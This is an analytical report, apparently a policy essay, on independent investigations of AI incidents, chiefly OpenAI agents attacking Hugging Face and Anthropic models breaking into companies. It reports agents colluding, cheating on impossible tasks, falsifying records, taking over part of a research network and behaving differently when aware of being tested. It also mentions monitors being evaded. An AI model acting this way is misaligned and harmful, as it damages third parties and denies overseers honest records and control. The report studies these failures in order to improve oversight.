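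The investigators also had no protection against deliberate lies from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the transcripts it was now reading showed many agents doing the same. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. Cotra says in the interview that their method was "completely not robust" to a model that held back the most worrying material.

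These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The investigators measured the message board's size mostly with simple text searches, which a person can repeat, but they relied on an AI model's judgement for the number of agents that joined the attack and their motives. A model that reads too charitably will miss bad behaviour more often than it invents it, so the reassuring findings are the least secure, especially the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. The investigators also warn that their analysis agents may have erred in the other direction, by making the coordination sound more impressive than it was.

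Investigators could improve the analysis by having another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts. In their account of the analysis, they name only OpenAI's models and do not say whether they could have used others. OpenAI might have been reluctant to share its agents' reasoning with a competitor's model, but it could have run a freely available model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did. Investigators could also plant invented examples of deception among the real transcripts and count how many the AI reader reports. The share it missed would help them judge how far to trust it when it found no deception.

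### What METR had proposed in July

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR described what a thorough investigation of such an incident should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Most of the August questions come from METR's proposal, but several of the proposal's most important questions were left out, as was much of the access needed to answer them.

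| METR's proposal in July | The investigation in August |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions | Covered |
| How the agents reasoned, and whether they deceived people or colluded | Covered |
| Whether the incident was part of a broader pattern | Excluded |
| Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Excluded |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Excluded |
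| Whether the planned fixes would address the cause | Excluded |
| Access to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for users of the main board, July 7–13 |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |

METR also suggested experiments in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. This would be expensive, but it is one of the few ways to test whether a suspected cause produced the behaviour or merely preceded it.

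The excluded questions matter because the right remedy depends on why a model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that takes a destructive action. If the model was confused, a filter that holds such actions until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to get around its developer's controls, it will get around the filter too, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive measures.

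The August findings don't settle why OpenAI's agents broke the rules. The agents knew they were breaking them, so confusion about the task is not a good explanation. They might have learned in training to cheat whenever a task looked impossible, or to put the wishes of other agents first. Removing impossible tasks from tests would help with the first problem but do little about the second. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to run the model on solvable tasks with a message board and on impossible tasks without one.

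The transcripts also don't show how much further the agents would have gone. One agent decided not to shut down Hugging Face's machines, but the other 700 or so might have acted differently if shutting them down had been the only way to pass. This should be tested, because when Anthropic reran its own incidents, the model that had stopped of its own accord usually carried on.

METR had estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and had suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The August investigation established those facts well, and it should count as the first stage of the inquiry METR proposed, with the search for causes still to be done.

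### Scope and editorial control

Much of the criticism after publication concerned the period the investigation covered, which began weeks after agents first used message boards in training and ended just before they took over part of OpenAI's research network. Many readers found that takeover more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra says that everything she knows about those later days comes from OpenAI's report. As she reads it, later agents running on a different model found the earlier agents' messages and built on them. They also managed to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, which the first group had started but failed to finish. If so, the later agents were continuing the earlier agents' work after the attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13.

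Some critics argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned that agents had been coordinating before the test began. They reasoned that without records of that earlier coordination, nobody could explain how the behaviour started, and that OpenAI would still get credit for an independent investigation. Greenblatt replied to one of them that root causes were outside the agreed scope, as the report states. That is a fair defence of the report, but it does not answer the complaint that OpenAI set the scope.

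Withdrawing would probably have been a mistake. By staying and pointing out the gaps, the investigators obtained far more evidence than they had at the start. OpenAI had no obligation to give them access, and if they had left in early August, the public would have had only the company's account of what the agents were thinking. But they could have chosen a more modest title than "Brief independent investigation". Although they are open about the limits, a reader who sees only a headline will assume that someone independent has investigated the whole incident.

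The other main objection is that OpenAI had too much control over the text. It used its right to redact, commented on several drafts, and could decline to invite the same investigators back. In response to its comments, the investigators corrected errors and also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Critics argued that people in most other industries would not call such a report independent.

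Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The footnote is unusually candid, and it gives evidence both for and against the report's independence. Despite OpenAI's influence, the report includes bad news for the company, most notably that some of its agents had falsified their records. No one has shown that a factual claim in the report is wrong because of pressure from OpenAI. But readers cannot see the earlier drafts, so they cannot judge how much milder the wording became. The statement about redactions does not settle this, because it covers only information that OpenAI removed,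 not changes of emphasis that the authors agreed to make.

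## The argument for bringing in outside investigators

OpenAI invited outsiders in after its break-in, and Anthropic arranged a review by METR, but no law made either company do so. The case for expecting it of every company after a serious failure has four premises:

1. A company has reasons to give a mild account of its own failure.
2. Regulators, customers and rival developers have to act on that account.
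3. Outsiders with enough access reach a more reliable account.
4. The gain in reliability is worth more than the investigation costs.

The argument depends on all four premises, but it doesn't require accusing the company of lying. An account that understates a failure does little damage if nobody relies on it, and a company's bias justifies bringing in outsiders only if they would do better.

### Do companies play down their failures?

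Companies have good legal reasons to be careful about admitting what their staff knew and when, because an AI failure can lead to lawsuits and calls for liability. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The next day, Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it," arguing that developers should be liable for the damage their systems cause.

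A company can give a mild account without saying anything false. It can leave out awkward facts, as OpenAI did when it omitted the warnings of May and June from its first post, or it can choose the gentler of two defensible readings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a risk assessment, not an incident, but it shows how choosing the gentler reading can look. METR's reviewers saw a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. One disagreement doesn't prove bias, but Anthropic's reading was the more convenient one for the company.

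The obvious objection is that companies often benefit from candour. A company that hides a failure and gets caught will look worse than one that owned up, and customers may trust a developer more for admitting mistakes. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that, as far as it knew, no victim had noticed, and later withdrew its own explanation of them. In its August 31 post, Anthropic also volunteered two mistakes that a company bent on minimising its failures would have kept quiet about: it had accidentally trained on models' chains of thought in some runs, and its staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training tasks.

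But candour benefits a company most when the truth is likely to come out anyway. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI would have risked being found out if it had stayed silent. According to CNAS, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the August investigators, expects companies to feel more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents contained within their own systems, which can stay hidden.

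Anthropic also did not change its mind entirely on its own. By August 31 it was already planning the METR review, and it found its fourth incident while gathering records for that review. Knowing that an outsider would read the files may have made Anthropic more thorough. If so, outside review can lead a company to find problems before the reviewers do, a benefit that won't appear in the reviewers' findings.

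People who work with a system every day also get used to its oddities and can miss the ones that are symptoms of a problem. METR (2026) describes how, in March, an attacker stole a key to its account for publicly available AI models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR had no motive to hide the theft, but its staff missed it partly because they were used to heavy usage and to odd error messages that meant nothing. The premise is therefore stronger if it covers habit as well as self-interest.

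### Who has to rely on the company's account

A company can often repair a fault without explaining it to anyone. OpenAI's repair of its package server in early July lasted only days, but a lasting repair required the company itself to understand the fault better, which a public account would not have achieved.

This objection works for a fault that only one company has, but not for one that other companies share without knowing it. Willison (2026) relays news that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google confirmed the break-ins months later. Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

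All four developers therefore needed to know whether the trouble lay in Irregular's test environments or in their own models. They could simply seal the environments if nothing else was at fault, but if the models were also at fault, every other task that gave them access to outside systems was a risk too. In its July account, Anthropic put most of the blame on the set-up, which gave the other three a reason to choose the simpler repair. But researchers who spoke about the Hugging Face attack expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

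Lawmakers also depend on these accounts. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking it to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised, and asking whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the September 30 hearing, according to Hawley. METR's president, Painter (2026), told senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed AI systems do.

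Insurers also need trusted outside assessments. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers can hardly price catastrophic AI risk today because they have no such assessments.

None of these people needs the account to be public. A regulator could read the full version in confidence, and rival developers could get a technical version without the commercial details. The premise therefore supports getting a reliable account to the people who must act on it, while how much everyone else should see is a separate decision.

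### Do outsiders reach a more reliable account?

The August investigation at OpenAI is the most direct evidence, and it supports using outside investigators. The investigators discovered that their first transcripts were far from complete. Once they had more, they found that agents had falsified some entries. However, this doesn't show what OpenAI would have found alone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outsiders' assessment informed the company's own analysis, and that CrowdStrike helped validate key findings.

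Outsiders start out knowing much less than the staff. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's researchers throughout. They worked with one to check that some 18.8 million other entries in the message board's storage were not messages. They also needed OpenAI to look up the exact times of 20 actions so they could test their reconstructed timeline. OpenAI's safety filters for cybersecurity interfered with their analysis until the company gave them a version without the filters.

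The best reply is that outsiders need to be able to check insiders, not replace them. In August, the investigators found the gap in the transcripts, and staff who knew the systems filled it. Neither group would have done as well alone. This approach requires staff who are free to answer questions and a company that wants the inquiry to succeed.

A more serious worry is that outsiders see only what the company shows them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But a reviewer who has only the company's report can judge only whether its reasoning is coherent, and that reasoning may be coherent even if the report omits an incident.

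With more access, outside investigators can test for omissions by checking whether each event in a record made elsewhere, such as a victim's logs, also appears in the company's files. This catches careless omissions and makes deliberate ones harder. A company determined to deceive could still defeat the check by removing matching entries from every source it controls. Voluntary investigations are therefore reliable mainly when the company is honest but may be mistaken, which probably describes most cases so far.

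Outsiders may also read intentions into engineering faults, since people who study misalignment for a living may be quick to find it. One of the August investigators wrote a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, with the subtitle "It's a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated advanced AI as a possible catastrophe.

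The published findings don't support this worry. Wijk and colleagues attributed the agents' cheating partly to an engineering fault, the large share of impossible tasks in the test. They also found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, though an alarmist would have wanted to report deception.

Insiders are biased in the opposite direction, toward finding an engineering fault, which is cheaper to fix and less embarrassing than a model that knowingly does harm. Demanding evidence that distinguishes between the explanations makes more sense than looking for people with no leanings. Xiyue suggests that the first questions should include mundane explanations, such as faulty logs or a model repeating its training data, and that the preliminary report should rank the competing explanations and preserve any disagreement among the investigators. Someone can then test those explanations,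 as Anthropic did when it reran its own incidents and found evidence against its first explanation.

### What inquiries in other fields have found

Freedman and Hadfield point out that Boeing is not the only judge of whether its aircraft are ready to fly, and that listed companies don't certify their own accounts. These comparisons show that other industries distrust self-assessment, but not that outsiders find more. For that, we need cases where someone compared outsiders' findings with a company's own.

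One argument for outside investigators comes from American hospitals. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' internal incident reports with the harm that physicians had identified by reading a sample of patients' records. Hospital staff had failed to report 86% of the harmful events, often because they did not think of them as reportable. The comparison carries over well to AI companies, which also keep detailed records for other purposes. The transcripts that recorded Anthropic's break-ins, for example, went unread for months. However, the hospital study is stronger evidence that outsiders can help notice failures than that they can help explain them.

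The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows how outside investigators can help explain a failure. While the shuttle was still in orbit, some NASA engineers worried about a piece of foam insulation that had struck the wing. They asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Shuttle managers initially doubted that the foam could have done fatal damage. The board that investigated the accident arranged a test in which a gas gun fired foam at a wing panel, and the foam punched a large hole in it. The board was able to help because it was free to take the engineers' worry seriously and had the means to test it, not because it knew more than people inside NASA.

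At OpenAI, too, some staff had seen the warning signs before anyone in charge understood them. But the August investigators had no equivalent of the foam test, because they could not run the model behind most of the attack. The comparison therefore supports outside investigations that can run the model much more than it supports the August investigation. The foam test inquiry may also be unrepresentative, because inquiries tend to become famous when they find something.

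The best controlled evidence shows that outside auditors can report falsely when the companies they audit choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

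An outsider who depends on the company may therefore be no improvement, so the choice of investigator matters as much as the decision to have one. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI failures, because a pollution reading has a true value that someone can measure again, whereas two honest experts can read the same transcript and disagree about why the model acted as it did.

### Secrets and security

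An outside investigation may reveal too much to be worthwhile, even if it produces a more reliable account. The evidence that explains a model's behaviour often shows how the company built it, which competitors would love to know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how serious this problem can be. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did this to protect information that could accelerate other AI developers. Some of the removals were hard even to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

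Publishing the details of one company's methods could harm the public as well as the company if it helps other companies build dangerous systems sooner. The usual reply is to separate what investigators may see from what they may publish. Xiyue would divide the information by function. The public would learn who is investigating and whether the company has paused access to the model. Evaluators and officials would see much more, and only people with an operational need would get details that could help someone repeat an attack. Each secret would have to be justified by a specific risk, and somebody would review that justification later.

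This works, but readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions about Anthropic freely, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list much of what it could and could not discuss. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot assess for themselves. Relying on METR is an improvement if it has less at stake than Anthropic, but it is much worse than seeing the evidence.

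Evaluators can also be hacked, and METR has come close. In early May, someone tipped it off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a tool that could access unpublished evaluation data. The tool's database was not supposed to hold anything sensitive, but some output from sensitive models had ended up there. The attackers probed the tool in passing, but METR believes that they never found the flaw and that nobody took sensitive data.

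METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones. An evaluator that works with several developers will still be a tempting target, because a single break-in could expose secrets from all of them. The safest option is to leave the evidence with the developer. The August investigators did their analysis at OpenAI's offices, on data the company provided there. But outsiders who work on a company's machines depend on the company for their tools.

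The way the flaw in METR's tool was found is also a good argument for outside scrutiny. METR's own staff had not noticed it until an independent security researcher found it and told them.

### Delay and discouraged disclosure

Neither of the main cases shows an inquiry holding up repairs, though companies might reasonably fear that it would. OpenAI had shut off its research model before the investigators arrived, and Anthropic had restarted most of its training while the METR review was still being planned. Repairs can go ahead once somebody has copied the evidence, except for locking away the model, which investigators need to run.

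An outside inquiry takes up the time of staff who are still busy with the company's own investigation, and publication can be slow. The August investigators submitted a first draft on August 1, three days after agreeing the terms. They then analysed more data and went through several rounds of comments and redactions, so the public had to wait until August 26. A short early statement of the settled facts would have shortened that wait.

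The August investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, plus the time of three people. That is a modest expense for a large AI company, but it would be a larger share of a public body's budget. CNAS puts the annual budget of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at roughly $10 million, so the computing for one such investigation would use about 4% of it.

The most difficult objection is that companies may stop disclosing incidents if disclosure leads to an outside investigation. Suppose that a company's own disclosure is worth 100 units to everybody else, and that an investigation adds another 25. If investigations lead companies to conceal one in five of the incidents they would otherwise have disclosed, the remaining four-fifths are worth 125 each, which averages out at 100, the same as without investigations. In general, the policy is beneficial only if the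 share of incidents that companies newly conceal is below G ÷ (V + G), where V is the value of the company's disclosure and G is the gain from the investigation. This leaves aside the direct costs of investigating.

Under the formula, how much extra concealment the policy can withstand depends on how reliable companies' own accounts are. If they are already reliable, G is small and even a little extra concealment cancels the gain. If they are poor, G may be as large as V, in which case the policy would still be worthwhile even if it led companies to hide up to half of incidents.

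The share of incidents that companies conceal also depends on the kind of incident. After an attack on another company, the victim may speak up, so concealment is risky and the prospect of an investigation should deter little disclosure. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside the company, there is no outside victim to report it. Greenblatt's point about hidden incidents applies most strongly to these cases, and requiring a full inquiry after every admission could seriously discourage companies from disclosing them. One solution is to begin by investigating incidents that harm outsiders, and to handle contained ones through confidential reporting unless they are very serious.

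Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, the lawyers who analysed the state reporting laws, hold a similar view. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they want investigations to open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident, with legal protection for certain confidential information. They would give one agency priority, so that a company does not face several inquiries at once. They also object that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. A legal duty to report would further reduce the discouragement, because staying silent would also carry a penalty.

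### Three things an outsider can check

An outside investigator can try to establish what happened, why the model did it, or whether the company's fix works. The four premises don't support these aims equally, and each requires quite different access.

| Question | Company's stake in the answer | Access an outsider needs | Case for outside inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Embarrassment and liability, though victims hold some of the evidence | Transcripts, logs, staff interviews, and a way to test for gaps | Strong, with moderate costs |
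| Why did the model do it? | A cheap repair or an expensive one | The model, its prompts, the freedom to rerun events, and training records | Strongest need, but the least certain answers and the most secrets |
| Does the fix work? | Whether products and training can resume | The repaired system, permission to attack it, and later models | Strong, if the model does not recognise the test |

The easiest question for outside investigators to answer well is what happened. There is evidence in several places, and they can compare it without learning much about how the company trains its models. The company's own factual account may be mostly accurate, as Anthropic's was, so outside investigators help mainly by finding what it left out. An investigation of this kind takes weeks and should be the minimum after any serious incident that harms people outside the company.

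A company's account of an AI failure is most likely to be wrong about why the model did what it did. The cause affects both how blame is assigned and how much the repair costs. To find it, investigators have to rerun the model under changed conditions, and even then they may need to know how the company trained it.

Anthropic's accidental training on chains of thought shows why investigators need access to training records. Anthropic tries to avoid such training because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. An investigator who quotes a model's reasoning as evidence of its motives therefore needs to know whether that model was affected, and the transcript won't show this. Training records are also what companies are least willing to share. Outsiders who have only transcripts should describe what the agents wrote about their reasons, without drawing conclusions about the cause.

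**Whether the fix works** gets the least attention, though it is probably what customers and neighbouring companies care about most. Wijk and colleagues thought the safety filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they had no mandate to check.

Checking a fix often requires less confidential information than finding a cause. An outsider can attack a monitor without knowing how the company trained the model behind it, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. An outsider could also reread a sample of the warnings that staff have dismissed. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in training too long. An outsider could measure within a few days how often this still happens.

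A model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and both saw newer models behave better. They disagree about the reason. Better training may have made the newer models safer, or the models may have been more aware of being evaluated.

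After a fix, a model may misbehave less often in tests because its behaviour has improved or because it recognises that it is being tested. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect good behaviour on the real internet. Testers can make the test environment harder to recognise and see whether the improvement persists. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with those in which it doesn't, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A company that wants to resume work has a strong incentive to accept the improved results without checking further, so outside investigators should design these tests. They will also have to repeat the tests for each new model, since a fix that works for one may fail on a successor that is better at finding ways around it.

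## Who should investigate, and with what powers

METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI let them, and OpenAI chose which weeks they would study. They also took no fee and published findings that embarrassed the company. Whether this made them independent depends on what the word means. An investigator can be independent in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask seven separate questions:

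- Money: does the investigator's income depend on the company, or on people who profit from it?
- Personal ties: do the investigators have friends, partners or former colleagues there?
- Scope: who chooses the questions and the period?
- Access: can the investigators see the records, staff and models they need?
- Publication: can the company block, edit or redact the findings?
- Compulsion: can the investigators obtain evidence that the company would prefer to keep?
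- Termination: can the company end the arrangement?

Money and personal ties affect what investigators want to find. The other questions are about whether they can get evidence and publish their findings. Even an investigator with no ties to the company would be useless without access to its records.

### Evaluators invited after an incident

In September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to independently investigate the four break-ins by Anthropic's models. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR can therefore check whether the models had behaved this way before, a check that OpenAI's terms ruled out in August. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides have to agree to an extension, so Anthropic could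 end the investigation by refusing one.

METR does not appear to have published any results yet. If the eight weeks began on September 9, when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on November 4. METR's *Updates* listed no report on the incidents as of November 23, and its home page showed none on December 5.

The delay may have an ordinary explanation. METR and Anthropic may have extended the work, and METR was finishing another large assessment of Anthropic during the same weeks. But outsiders can't tell whether METR is still investigating or has finished and is negotiating redactions. Meanwhile, only Anthropic has explained in detail why Claude attacked real companies. Future agreements could set a date by which investigators must publish their findings or explain the delay.

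A company that invites investigators after a public failure is under pressure to offer them good terms. But it can choose people it expects to be sympathetic, and they have to learn how its systems work while the evidence ages.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator avoids some of these problems because it is already inside the company. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools. Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

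Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier company accept a team of evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

The main advantage of an embedded evaluator for incident work is that they can notice events the company has not yet recognised as incidents. An evaluator at OpenAI on June 27 might have asked why the on-call staff were letting the test continue. They could also have made sure somebody copied the records before the repairs began.

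People who share an office for months tend to become friends and adopt the same habits. American bank regulators rotate their lead examiners partly for this reason, and AI evaluators could do the same, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

METR's work on Anthropic this autumn shows how much the terms can vary, even between the same two organisations.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
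|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of a risk report, October | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, November | The model, through an interface for programs, and some company information | Could review and edit the summary |
| Assessment of how fast AI is speeding up research, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

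Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to write the October review before Anthropic announced the embedded access, and they expect different terms in future. The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 shows why access matters. METR (2026) made its observations in September and refers readers who want its broader view to the November assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

That assessment is the best test so far of what close access achieves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

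Close access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) presents both versions. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible, but readers would have had a different impression if they had seen the private version.

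Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, which is much better than silent redaction, but Anthropic still decided which evidence readers could see.

The problem would be worse in an incident investigation. Readers could still check the basic events against victims' accounts, but the explanation of the failure might depend on training details that only the company knows. One remedy is to let a government agency or a person both sides trust decide disputed redactions. The company would have to explain what harm each disclosure would do, and the evaluator why readers need it.

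### The case against relying on METR

Gyges (2026) published the most thorough attack on embedded evaluation, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, in September, the same month as Amodei's proposal. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

Gyges's main objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated, and that the managers who control the accountant's career should not have such ties either.

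The objection about money is partly that METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, which would otherwise cost a great deal, though it refuses their cash. Gyges also traces donations to METR back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR grew out of. It later funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

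Coefficient is also the largest funder associated with effective altruism, so this overlaps with the broader complaint that evaluators and some AI company staff come from the same movement. A shared background can help, since people who have worried about AI for years are more likely to recognise a dangerous failure. But evaluators and staff may also share assumptions that neither would think to question, such as which risks deserve attention.

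METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations that frontier company employees make or direct. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It has a wide range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute.

This answers part of the complaint about money, because having many donors makes it easier to lose one. But the rule, as METR summarises it, does not mention people who invest in AI companies without working for them, the people Gyges is worried about. The free tokens are also awkward under Anthropic's own test, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could accept them only for examining the company that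 provides them, and pay for the rest.

METR could do more about conflicts of interest, because disclosing a friendship does not remove the conflict. Gyges suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. A simpler rule would keep anyone with a close friend or partner at a company off that company's cases. In a small field, this might exclude some of the best-qualified people, but a report by slightly less expert investigators may be more useful if the public trusts them.

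METR's published work gives little sign that its ties have made it reluctant to criticize. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold, and one of METR's researchers showed how to get past Anthropic's monitors. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. But readers can't see any criticism that METR softened or left out.

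Gyges also accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison with bank regulators. METR had earlier explained, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity after Amodei's proposal, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standard safety claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control. She wants the evidence to be public so that others can help work out the standards, which makes the redactions in November a serious loss.

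Anthropic defends the arrangement by arguing that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Outsiders with deep access can see the evidence and give the public reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators makes it harder to silence criticism by dropping one of them. But each has its own interests. Accenture, for example, partners with Anthropic to sell services that use Claude, although it is too large to depend on one partner.

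METR is too small to place six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. That would take 36 people, and METR's website lists 25 technical staff. Gyges notes that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

Investigating serious incidents is more manageable. Suppose each investigation takes three people eight weeks, or 24 person-weeks. If METR's 25 technical staff each work 46 weeks a year and spend a fifth of that time on investigations, they could complete about nine a year. That might be enough for the worst cases, but not for the tens of thousands of episodes that companies and researchers were examining in September. More money would help only gradually, because AI companies compete for the same people and can pay them more. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that evaluators need expertise and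 repeatable tests as well as access.

METR's lack of legal power is the hardest of these objections to overcome, though Gyges considers it the least serious. METR can find new donors, hire more people and keep staff off cases that involve their friends, but it cannot stop Anthropic from asking it to leave. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. Only three had no company involvement, and all three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone could download. An evaluator without legal powers needs the company's permission to examine a model that has not been released this way.

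### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on what he calls "super intelligence". The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly known as xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

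Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord now has deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies will hire external safety auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

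This order is odd because auditors need a standard to judge a company's practice against. They can start by learning how the company works, but the company should not present any early approval as proof that it is safe.

The companies will also hire their own auditors, an arrangement that led to many false readings in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a large loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance services, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but her question is a good one. A government body could address this problem by assigning auditors to companies and having other people recheck some of the auditors' work.

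An auditor who monitors safety also needs explicit authority to investigate incidents. Otherwise, the company could treat a break-in as outside the contract. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding accord could require companies to let auditors investigate and to keep them on until they finish.

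### A private verifier with a state licence

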